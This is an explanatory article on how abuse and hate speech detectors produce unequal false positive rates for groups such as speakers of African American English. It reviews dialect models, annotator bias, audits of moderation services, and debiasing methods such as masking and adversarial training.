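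A high AUC does not mean that the classifier can reliably identify individuals. A version based on single words assigned 83.7% of people to the correct one of the four groups, but labelling everyone white would have been correct for 80.8%. When the groups were equal in size, its accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar advise using such models only for whole populations. Combining text with other information can improve predictions, as surnames did here. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017), a review of earlier studies, found that adding profile details or information about a user's network considerably improved predictions of race.

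Chen and colleagues tested how well emoji use alone could predict gender. Of their classifier's 1,370 features, 1,356 recorded how much a person used each emoji, and only nine described how often and in what patterns the person used emoji overall. For people with at least 100 messages containing emoji, the classifier predicted gender correctly 81.1% of the time. Always guessing "woman" would have been right 65.3% of the time.

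The advantage shrank for people with fewer than 20 such messages, where accuracy was 60.8%, against 54.8% for always choosing the more common gender. An abuse detector often has only one post, so it should usually be able to infer even less about the author's gender from emoji. Words were also more informative than emoji. In a smaller group of English speakers, a classifier based on text reached 85.5% accuracy, and one based on emoji reached 75.8%.

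### How researchers decide who belongs to a group

All these comparisons depend on how researchers determined each person's group. Robertson and colleagues' annotators judged skin colour from photos, and skin colour is not the same as race. An and Weber's software had three racial categories and none for Hispanic people, although about 28% of New Yorkers identify as Hispanic or Latino. It also made mistakes about gender, classifying only 82% of users whose profiles contained words such as "mother" or "girl" as female. Random errors like these make groups look more alike than they are, so the real gaps in hashtag use could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

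Labels based on other people's impressions can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested a model trained on an older dataset, in which annotators had judged each user's race from the profile and tweets. The model's AUC was 0.946 when predicting whom the annotators had judged to be African American, but 0.859 when predicting users' own reports. The annotators had probably relied on some of the same words as the model, including stereotypical ones.

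Studies based on photos also leave many people out. An and Weber's software detected a face in only 49% of profile photos. Cesare found that Black users were less likely than white users to disclose personally identifying details, so the people left out may differ from those who remain. Self-reports avoid guesswork but cover only people willing to answer.

These datasets also shrink as people delete their accounts. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020) lists one dataset, labeled by crowdworkers, that was missing 60% of its users and had 308 left.

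Most of the figures come from Twitter in the 2010s, and habits and platforms have changed since. For example, Instagram now limits posts to five hashtags, so the heaviest hashtag users stand out less than they once did. Bluesky doesn't automatically insert a name in replies, so a group that replies often won't necessarily have a high mention count.

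## How group differences become unequal error rates

A detector that relies on a signal makes more mistakes about people who use that signal innocently. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, 50 of them abusive. A particular hashtag appears in 60% of the abusive posts in both groups, but also in 30% of group A's harmless posts and 10% of group B's. The table shows the results if a detector flags every post with the hashtag.

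| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 285 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Precision | 9.5% | 24% |

The detector has no information about who wrote a post. It catches the same share of abuse in both groups, but it wrongly flags 285 posts by group A and 95 by group B.

### Why leaving out race or gender does not help

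The hashtag acts as a proxy for group membership, so this is proxy discrimination. It requires no intent, and deleting group labels would not fix the example, because the data never contained any.

Leaving out the author's group can stop a classifier from correcting the error. Across both groups, the hashtag appears in 60% of abusive posts and 20% of harmless ones (380 of 1,900), so it multiplies the odds of abuse by 3. The multiplier is only 2 within group A and 6 within group B. A classifier trained on all the posts learns the multiplier of 3, which overstates the evidence that group A's posts are abusive. A classifier given the author's group could use the right multiplier for each, though judging posts by their author's race raises legal and ethical problems.

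Removing the hashtag would close the gap here, but it would also remove the detector's only evidence. Real detectors have thousands of features, many of which differ a little between groups. Words are especially informative about race, so a detector that uses the text can learn many other proxies for it.

### A dialect model built from census data

Nearly all the evidence of unequal error rates in abuse detection concerns words and dialect, not emoji, hashtags, mentions or links. Most of it is about African American English (AAE), a variety of English used by many Black Americans. AAE has its own grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be tripping" means that it happens habitually.

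To compare error rates, researchers first have to work out which tweets are in AAE. Many use the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They built it in four steps:

1. They took 59.2 million US tweets from 2013 that came with a location, written by 2.8 million users.
2. They looked up the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of these areas for each user.
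3. They set up four vocabularies, for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods.
4. A program repeatedly assigned every word in every tweet to one of the four vocabularies until the assignments settled down.

Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the chance of assigning a word to vocabulary k is proportional to

(how typical the word is of k) × (nₖ + 10cₖ),

where nₖ is the number of other words in the tweet currently assigned to k, and cₖ is group k's share of the population in the user's neighbourhoods. The 10 means that the neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words. Tweets averaged about nine words, so a tweet's location and its wording had roughly equal influence. For new tweets without a location, the model relies on the words alone.

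Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against earlier research on AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black vocabulary as in the others, and "sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as common. Users whose language matched the Black vocabulary tweeted three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be", 8.7 to 14.3 times as often as users whose language matched the white one. But not all African Americans use AAE, some AAE speakers are not African American, and the researchers call their census figures only a rough proxy for an author's background.

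### Which posts researchers collect

Bias can enter before anyone labels a post. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that African American English (AAE) is over-represented in the 2017 dataset that Davidson helped build by searching Twitter for terms from a slur lexicon. Some of those terms are common in AAE and appear on Twitter far more often than the others, so the search returned many AAE tweets. Most tweets in the dataset are labelled "offensive".

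Such a search can make a harmless signal look like evidence of abuse. In an invented example, researchers search for a slang word and collect 1,000 posts by group A, of which annotators label 700 offensive. They add 1,000 random posts by group B, 50 of them offensive. One hashtag appears in 20% of group A's posts and 2% of group B's, and within each group it is equally common in offensive and inoffensive posts. In the combined data, 64% of the posts with the hashtag are offensive, compared with 34% of those without it. A classifier could learn to treat the hashtag as a sign of offensiveness, although it does not help predict it within either group.

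Researchers often keep only tweets that software identifies as English, which can also disproportionately remove tweets in a dialect. When Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular program for this, it classified 13.2% of AAE tweets and 7.6% of white-aligned tweets (those whose wording matched the white vocabulary) as not English. They read 300 of the tweets that this program and Twitter's own had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Because emoji also seemed to cause errors, the researchers removed all emoji and mentions before the test, so the results don't show whether emoji widen the gap.

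### How annotators label them

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used the dialect model to estimate how likely each tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets was to be AAE, then correlated this probability with the annotators' labels. The link was mainly with labels for rude language rather than labels for hatred of a group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset, but only 0.14 with "hateful" in the Founta dataset and −0.06 with "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset.

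A correlation can't show whether the annotators misjudged AAE or the AAE tweets in these datasets were ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from both datasets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table shows each group's answers when asked whether the AAE tweets could offend anyone.

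| Information given | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that received extra information, with "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Workers also rated whether the tweet offended them personally, and that average fell significantly only when they saw the author's likely race, from 0.33 to 0.25.

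The same text therefore gets different labels depending on what the annotator knows. But the instructions also explained that certain words are usually harmless when Black people use them, which nearly gave annotators the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of this hint. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

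Annotators' views also affect the labels. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2022 study by Sap's team in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on a dataset labelled mostly by such annotators would learn to make both errors.

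Choosing annotators who oppose racism may not be enough to prevent racial bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested. A classifier trained on it still classified tweets by users of African American English as sexist about twice as often as tweets by other users.

### What the model adds

A classifier can turn a moderate bias in its training labels into a larger one. Suppose annotators label 60% of the tweets containing a certain AAE word as offensive, and the classifier has no other evidence. It gives each of these tweets a 60% probability of being offensive. Because that is above 50%, it labels all of them offensive, including the 40% that annotators considered fine.

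Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and measured its errors on tweets held out from training. In the table, "wrongly flagged" is the share of tweets without the "offensive" or "abusive" label that the model gave that label. "Wrongly passed" is the share of tweets with any negative label, including spam in the Founta dataset, that the model marked as fine.

| Training data | Test tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly passed |
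|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Founta | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The model trained on the Davidson dataset was more accurate on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned tweets, but it wrongly flagged AAE tweets five times as often. Most AAE tweets in that dataset were probably labelled offensive, so a model that nearly always chose "offensive" for them would usually be right. Comparing only accuracy would therefore suggest that the model worked better for AAE.

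The 46.3% includes some hateful tweets that the model marked as merely offensive, because tweets labelled hate speech were counted among those without the "offensive" label. But the calculation treats the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators mislabelled a friendly AAE tweet as offensive and the model gave it the same label, that counts as a success, so the actual false positive rate for AAE could be higher.

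Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested more datasets with a simpler model, a logistic regression on words and short phrases. They trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, Waseem and Hovy's, the activists' partly relabelled version of it, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran each classifier on tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, comparing 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was at least 80% from the Black vocabulary with 14.5 million by users who met the same threshold for the white one. The table shows the average share of tweets given each label across 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets.

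| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

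The one clear exception was the "racism" label from Waseem and Hovy's data, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets. The researchers suspect the classifier rarely used it because most of the racist tweets in the training data were about Muslims.

The gaps appear in datasets with different search terms, labels and annotators, so one badly built dataset is unlikely to explain them. But nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so the table shows how often the classifiers flagged each group, not how often they were wrong.

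### Objections to the dialect studies

One objection is that the dialect model and the abuse classifiers may rely on the same words. If a swear word is common in Black neighbourhoods, the dialect model counts it as evidence of AAE. If annotators also label tweets containing it as offensive, AAE and offensiveness will be correlated partly because both measures depend on that word.

To avoid relying on inferred dialect, Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. For AAE and white-aligned tweets, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1. The gap therefore doesn't depend on inferring dialect, but it is smaller between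 races than between dialects, as expected if many African Americans tweet mostly in standard English.

Another objection is that the groups may tweet about different things, or that one may really post more offensive tweets. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tried to make the comparison fairer by looking only at tweets that contained a particular word. They did this for two words, "b\*tch" and the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many African Americans use casually.

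Among tweets with the n-word variant, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets with the word as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. When tweets labelled "offensive" are also counted, it flagged over 99% in both groups. As in the two-group example, treating the word identically for everyone still affected Black-aligned tweets far more, because the word appeared in 2.25% of them and only 0.15% of white-aligned tweets.

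But these two words can't account for most of the gap. The same classifier flagged about 22% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a difference of roughly 14 percentage points. Tweets containing the two words account for at most 3.3 of those points, based on how often each group used the words and how often the classifier flagged tweets containing them. Some other gaps persisted or grew among tweets containing the same word. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets with "b\*tch" as hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

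Sap and colleagues made a similar check by removing all tweets with a given word and recalculating the correlations, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the link between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets with the n-word variant.

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) looked at subject matter more directly in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text comes from each group. After removing spam and duplicates, they fitted a model with 30 topics to 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset. They let each topic's share of a tweet vary with the tweet's abuse label and the probability that it was written in African American English (AAE).

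Most topics had no association with AAE. Only two were strongly linked to abuse labels. One consisted of casual swearing and became much more common as the probability of AAE rose. For a tweet with about an 80% probability of being AAE, the model's expected share for this topic was more than half. The other topic mixed angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography, and became less common in abusive tweets as the probability of AAE rose.

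Annotators' association of AAE with abuse was concentrated in tweets with casual swearing. In one typical tweet from the swearing topic, the user complained about Mississippi and attacked nobody. The Founta dataset's definition of "abusive" includes profanity that only shows intense emotion, so some annotators may have applied the definition correctly. If so, the definition itself disadvantages a community that swears casually.

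The same topic contained a racist imitation of AAE, which the dialect model could easily misclassify as genuine AAE. Davidson and Bhattacharya also acknowledge that the model may rely on the same cues as the annotators. Settling the question would require a large set of tweets by people who reported their own race, labeled for abuse by people who know the dialect.

### From words to counts

None of these studies tested whether counts of emoji, hashtags, mentions or links cause unequal error rates. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber replaced links and mentions with placeholder tokens, which stayed in the text the classifier learned from. In principle, a difference in how often the groups mention people could have contributed to the gaps, but the researchers did not examine which features caused them. Links can't have contributed because Blodgett and colleagues had removed every tweet with a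 web address.

The closest evidence on emoji comes from Li and colleagues' study of skin tones. Besides the differences in sentiment, they found that language models use more tokens to represent some tones, such as dark ones, than others. They did not test whether either difference leads a detector to flag more posts. Kirk and colleagues compared how well detectors handled emoji-based hate against different groups, but those groups were the targets of the abuse, not its authors.

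The step from words to counts is therefore an inference. The arithmetic of the two-group example applies to any feature, so a count that predicts abuse and differs between groups will produce unequal errors if a detector gives it enough weight. The size of the gap in errors depends on how much the groups differ, and they differ less in most counts than in words.

By An and Weber's figures for New York, a crude rule that flagged every tweet with a hashtag would have a false positive rate roughly 1.1 times as high for white users as for African American users, and 1.5 times as high for people aged 45 to 54 as for those aged 17 or under. This assumes that harmless tweets have hashtags as often as tweets in general. For a rule that flagged every emoji with a skin tone, Robertson and colleagues' figures suggest a rate about 1.6 times as high for users with the second-darkest skin tone as for those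 with the lightest, if both groups used such emoji equally often. These gaps are all much smaller than the fifteenfold difference in the use of the n-word variant. Particular hashtags could produce larger gaps, since some are used mostly by one community.

### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Unequal errors persisted when companies moved from word weights to neural networks. The Perspective API is the best-documented case. In 2018, Sap and colleagues found that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave an AAE version with "his ass" in place of "him" a score of 95%. Its scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, both rich in swearing, but at only 0.06 in a sample of ordinary tweets.

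Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent US drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often insult each other in fun, and the service scored these insults like real hostility.

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since 2018, so the old scores may no longer apply. The service is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close at the end of the month and users will get no direct help moving to another system.

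*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with about five million queries in 2024. On one dataset of short posts, half of them hateful, the false positive rate ranged from 41% for OpenAI to 77% for Google. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them toxic, Google's service flagged 385.

The researchers also swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, which avoids the objection about different topics. Using "gay" instead of the name of a dominant group raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test measures the effect of whom a post mentions, not who wrote it. But gay people who write about their own lives are likely to use the word often, so the error affects them much as a dialect penalty would.

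Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false positives and attributed 1% to 7% of each service's errors to dialect, and 6% to 27% to neutral statements that named a group. The dialect share depends on how many AAE posts the datasets contained, so a low share doesn't show that the services handle AAE well.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, an open model, gave AAE text average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those for text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These are ratios of average scores, so the gap in flagged posts depends on the threshold a platform chooses. If nearly all the identity hate scores are tiny, a platform may flag few posts despite the 8.8-fold difference.

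The most recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tests whether language models recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use with each other to express pride or friendship. It covers four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective. Each of the 300 test posts contains the n-word, a homophobic slur or a sexist slur. At least five members of the targeted group labelled each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

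For the three slurs, agreement between the systems and the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 in kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was highest for the sexist slur. For the n-word it was negative for nearly every system, and the best system reached 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Chance and Chang conclude that these errors burden Black users most.

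Several features of the test probably made the systems look worse than they would in practice. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not include this information. An earlier experiment by Sap and colleagues had shown that people judge differently when they know who is speaking. WildGuard was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Nearly half of the posts came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

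A second prompt told the models to assume that the author was a group member and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved GPT-4o's results but worsened Llama 3's. With the basic prompt, the models' explanations sometimes cited emoji and hashtags, a hint that these may have influenced the labels. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the audit did not remove the emoji and hashtags to see whether the labels changed.

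Error rates also differ between languages. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in 11 languages on pairs of harmful and harmless texts that look alike. The systems were worse than a native speaker at telling the texts apart in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew.

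They also found that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives. A system that detects almost no abuse in Arabic will rarely flag a harmless Arabic post, but it will also leave Arabic speakers exposed to abuse.

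## Testing for bias and reducing it

Most researchers who build hate speech detectors don't fully report whether the detectors' errors affect different groups equally. In Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review of 56 studies, as summarised by Vergani, only 20 (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

An audit of a detector that uses emoji, hashtags, mentions or links can have four steps: compare error rates between groups, change one signal to see whether the score changes, retrain the detector without the counts of these signals, and repeat the tests on another platform.

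### Comparing false positive rates

Auditors need harmless posts by members of each group, with labels from people who know how that group writes. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 200 harmless posts by group A and 20 of 200 by group B. The false positive rates are 15% and 10%, but samples this small could differ by five points through luck. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.033,

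so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 points lower for group A to 11.5 points higher. With 2,000 posts per group and the same rates, it runs from 3 to 7 points higher, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

This formula treats every post as independent evidence, although posts by the same person tend to resemble each other. A bootstrap that resamples authors instead of posts avoids this problem. The auditors draw authors at random, allowing repeats, keep all the posts by each author they draw, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

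A large dataset can still contain very few harmless posts from one group. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that 97% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) in its Davidson test set were labeled toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so misclassifying one more of them would raise the false positive rate by about two percentage points.

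The comparison is only as reliable as the labels, and it doesn't show which feature caused a gap. It also leaves out missed abuse, so auditors should report the share of abusive posts missed in each group too.

### Changing one signal at a time

Auditors can test whether a signal affects a classifier's predictions by changing only that signal in a post. They first have to decide whether the change would alter the post's correct label.

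| Original | Changed version | Should the score stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| "Great talk 👍" | "Great talk 👍🏿" | Yes |
| "Proud to be 🇳🇬" | "Proud to be 🇸🇪" | Yes |
| "@amina you're an idiot" | "you're an idiot" | Not necessarily, because the insult has lost its named target |
| Monkey emoji under a Black footballer's photo | Hearts under the same photo | No |

A change in score is evidence of bias only in the first two rows. For the "@" test, auditors should also record whether the score rises or falls, and compare the change with the effect of deleting a random token.

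Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured the effect of such swaps as the absolute difference between the probability a model gave to its original prediction and the average probability it gave to that prediction in the swapped versions. If a detector gives "harmless" a probability of 0.80 for the yellow thumbs-up and an average of 0.74 for the five skin tones, the difference is 0.06. Their swaps replaced words for groups, not emoji, but the calculation is the same.

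Swapping the group named in a sentence can show that an apparent gap comes from the test set. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models on sentences about seven groups. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But the test set included reclaimed slurs for only some of the groups, and these accounted for 8 of the 13 errors about Black people. On sentences that were identical except for the group's name, GLM's error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups.

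Another model, Hy4 Preview, still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the version about trans people as hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95, so the overall score did not reveal the gap.

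A skin-tone test on one model may not predict the result for another. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama and Qwen associated lighter-skinned emoji of people at work more strongly with positive emoji, while Mistral did the opposite. Mistral also used five tokens for the dark skin tone and two for each of the others, whereas Gemma and Qwen used one for every tone. The study measured the models' internal representations, so an auditor still has to test the detector itself by swapping skin tones.

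Passing a swap test doesn't guarantee equal error rates on real posts. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of news comments with the groups swapped. The average effect of swapping Black and white fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the gap in false positive rates between comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning white people grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points. Real comments about two groups also differ in topic and wording, which a swap holds constant.

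### Retraining and changing platforms

Next, the auditors should ablate the counts and compare each group's recall and false positive rate, as well as the overall score. Suppose adding a mention count raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.61, but also raises group A's false positive rate from 6% to 9% while group B's stays at 6%. A researcher who reported only F1 would call this an improvement. Because results vary by chance between training runs, the auditors should train the detector several times with the count and several times without it.

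If the detector also processes the text, this test measures only what the extra numbers add.

Repeating the audit on other platforms can reveal errors that don't appear on the original one. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, trained BERT on the Founta tweets and measured its false positive rate on posts that mention groups such as women or Muslims. The rate was 11.0% on Twitter, 29.9% on Reddit, 41.7% on Gab (a lightly moderated social network) and 40.2% on Stormfront. An increase like this shows that the detector doesn't transfer, but auditors can't tell from it which signal caused the errors, because the four platforms have different users, topics and labelling rules.

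### Equal false positive rates or equal precision

Even with perfect measurements, auditors may have to choose between two kinds of equality. Suppose a detector has 60% recall and a 4% false positive rate for both group A and group B, but 10% of group A's posts are abusive and 2% of group B's are. The table applies these rates to 10,000 posts from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
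| Abusive posts flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 120 of 200 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 360 of 9,000 | 392 of 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 4% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 23.4% |

Harmless authors in both groups face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, but a flag on a group B post is much more likely to be wrong. To raise group B's precision to 62.5% without missing more abuse, the detector could wrongly flag only 72 of that group's harmless posts, or 0.7%. Harmless authors in group A would then face more than five times the risk of those in group B.

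If the detector catches some abuse but also flags some harmless posts, it can't have equal recall, false positive rates and precision for the two groups unless abuse is equally common in both. The false positive rate matters more to someone who has done nothing wrong, while precision matters more to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag. The measured difference in base rates may also come partly from annotators mistaking harmless slang for abuse.

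### Retweets and mentions as signs of hate

Ramponi and Tonelli also looked for the tokens behind such errors. They used four English datasets collected without the usual keyword searches, and kept hate speech separate from other abuse.

| Platform | Hateful posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,688 | 19,888 |
| Twitter (Founta) | 3,937 | 70,554 |
| Gab | 1,785 | 24,829 |
| Stormfront | 1,192 | 9,256 |

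They replaced mentions and links with placeholder tokens, split hashtags into words, and removed duplicates, including 10,911 from the Founta data. Some duplicates differed only in their links, which suggested that bots had posted them. They then used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to rank every token by its association with the hateful label.

On Twitter, "rt" ranked third and "[user]" fifth, ahead of "idiot". Retweets normally begin with both tokens, which may partly explain why "[user]" ranked so high. Founta and colleagues describe filtering out retweets, but the version of the dataset in circulation evidently still has tweets marked "RT". The link placeholder was not in the top ten, and hashtags could appear only as ordinary words.

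Neither "rt" nor "[user]" was in the top ten for any other platform. Ramponi and Tonelli call "RT" spurious, meaning there is no reason to expect it to indicate hate. In one of their examples, BERT wrongly labelled a retweet saying "I'm mad at this" as hateful, although "mad" may have contributed because it was also associated with hate.

To find tokens that mattered across platforms, the researchers rescaled each platform's PMI scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged their logarithms. Two annotators sorted the top 200 tokens by whether they could be hateful and whether they referred to a minority. This produced 40 spurious identity terms, such as "muslim" and "women", and about 80 other spurious tokens, such as "people", "country" and word endings.

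The researchers then either deleted one of these groups of tokens from the training posts or masked it by replacing every token in the group with the same new symbol. They did not change the test posts. The table shows the results for the model trained on Twitter. F1 is macro-F1 multiplied by 100, and the other columns are false positive rates on posts that contain spurious identity terms.

| Treatment | F1, Twitter | Twitter | Reddit | Gab | Stormfront |
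|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 11.0% | 29.9% | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Delete identity terms | 67.7 | 7.0% | 17.5% | 28.0% | 21.7% |
| Mask identity terms | 66.7 | 5.4% | 12.6% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Delete other spurious tokens | 67.9 | 13.8% | 37.5% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| Mask other spurious tokens | 68.5 | 9.6% | 29.4% | 40.6% | 36.9% |

Masking identity terms halved the false positive rate on Twitter and lowered F1 by about two points. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking worked better than deletion because a deleted word's influence can pass to the words around it. That might also be why deleting the other tokens raised the false positive rate. On Twitter, the rise from 11.0% to 13.8% is only about twice the variation between training runs, but the rate also rose on all three other platforms.

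However, the paper doesn't report how much hate speech containing identity terms each model missed, so some of the improvement may have come from the models flagging fewer posts of every kind.

The appendix lists every token the researchers deleted or masked, and neither "rt" nor "[user]" is on it. They selected tokens by their average score across the four platforms, which lowers the scores of signals specific to Twitter. The experiment shows that masking identity words can reduce false positives, but the researchers didn't test masking mentions or retweet markers.

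### Training a detector to ignore dialect

Masking requires a list of tokens, but thousands of words and spellings can reveal a dialect. Xia and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about dialect. Their system had three parts: an encoder that turned each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier that predicted abuse from those numbers, and an adversary that used them to predict whether the tweet was in AAE. Training went as follows:

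1. Train the encoder and the abuse classifier in the normal way.
2. Train the adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's numbers.
3. Retrain the encoder and the abuse classifier to predict abuse while making the adversary's output as close as possible to 0.5, which is a guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

Step 3 minimises

α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (error from treating 0.5 as the adversary's correct answer).

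Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gave most of the weight to confusing the adversary. Higher values led to overfitting, and values near zero ruined abuse detection.

The table shows how often the model wrongly labeled AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive". The Blodgett sample has 20,000 tweets by users whose language matched the Black vocabulary, and Xia and colleagues assumed that all the tweets were harmless.

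| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett sample | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett sample | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method reduced false positives with the Founta data, and accuracy dropped only from 81.2% to 80.3%. It failed with the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues blame the shortage of harmless AAE tweets in the test set, but the false positive rate also rose slightly on the much larger Blodgett sample. A more basic problem may be that almost all AAE tweets in the Davidson data are labeled toxic, so the model has few examples from which to learn that AAE and abuse are different.

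The adversary became worse at recognising AAE, by 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other, but it still did better than chance. With further training, abuse detection got much worse. Xia and colleagues don't report false positive rates for tweets in other dialects, so their results don't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

Researchers could train an adversary to predict age or skin tone in the same way. But if they add a hashtag count after the encoder, the count and any information it carries about the author bypass the adversary.

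### Filtering and relabelling the training data

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several remedies on the Founta data, using RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. One was to train the model alongside a simple helper model that predicted toxicity from dialect alone. Because the helper already covers what dialect can predict, training pushes the main model to learn from other evidence. They discarded the helper after training.

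They also tried filtering the training tweets. One version kept only the third that were hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that easy tweets are more likely to contain misleading shortcuts.

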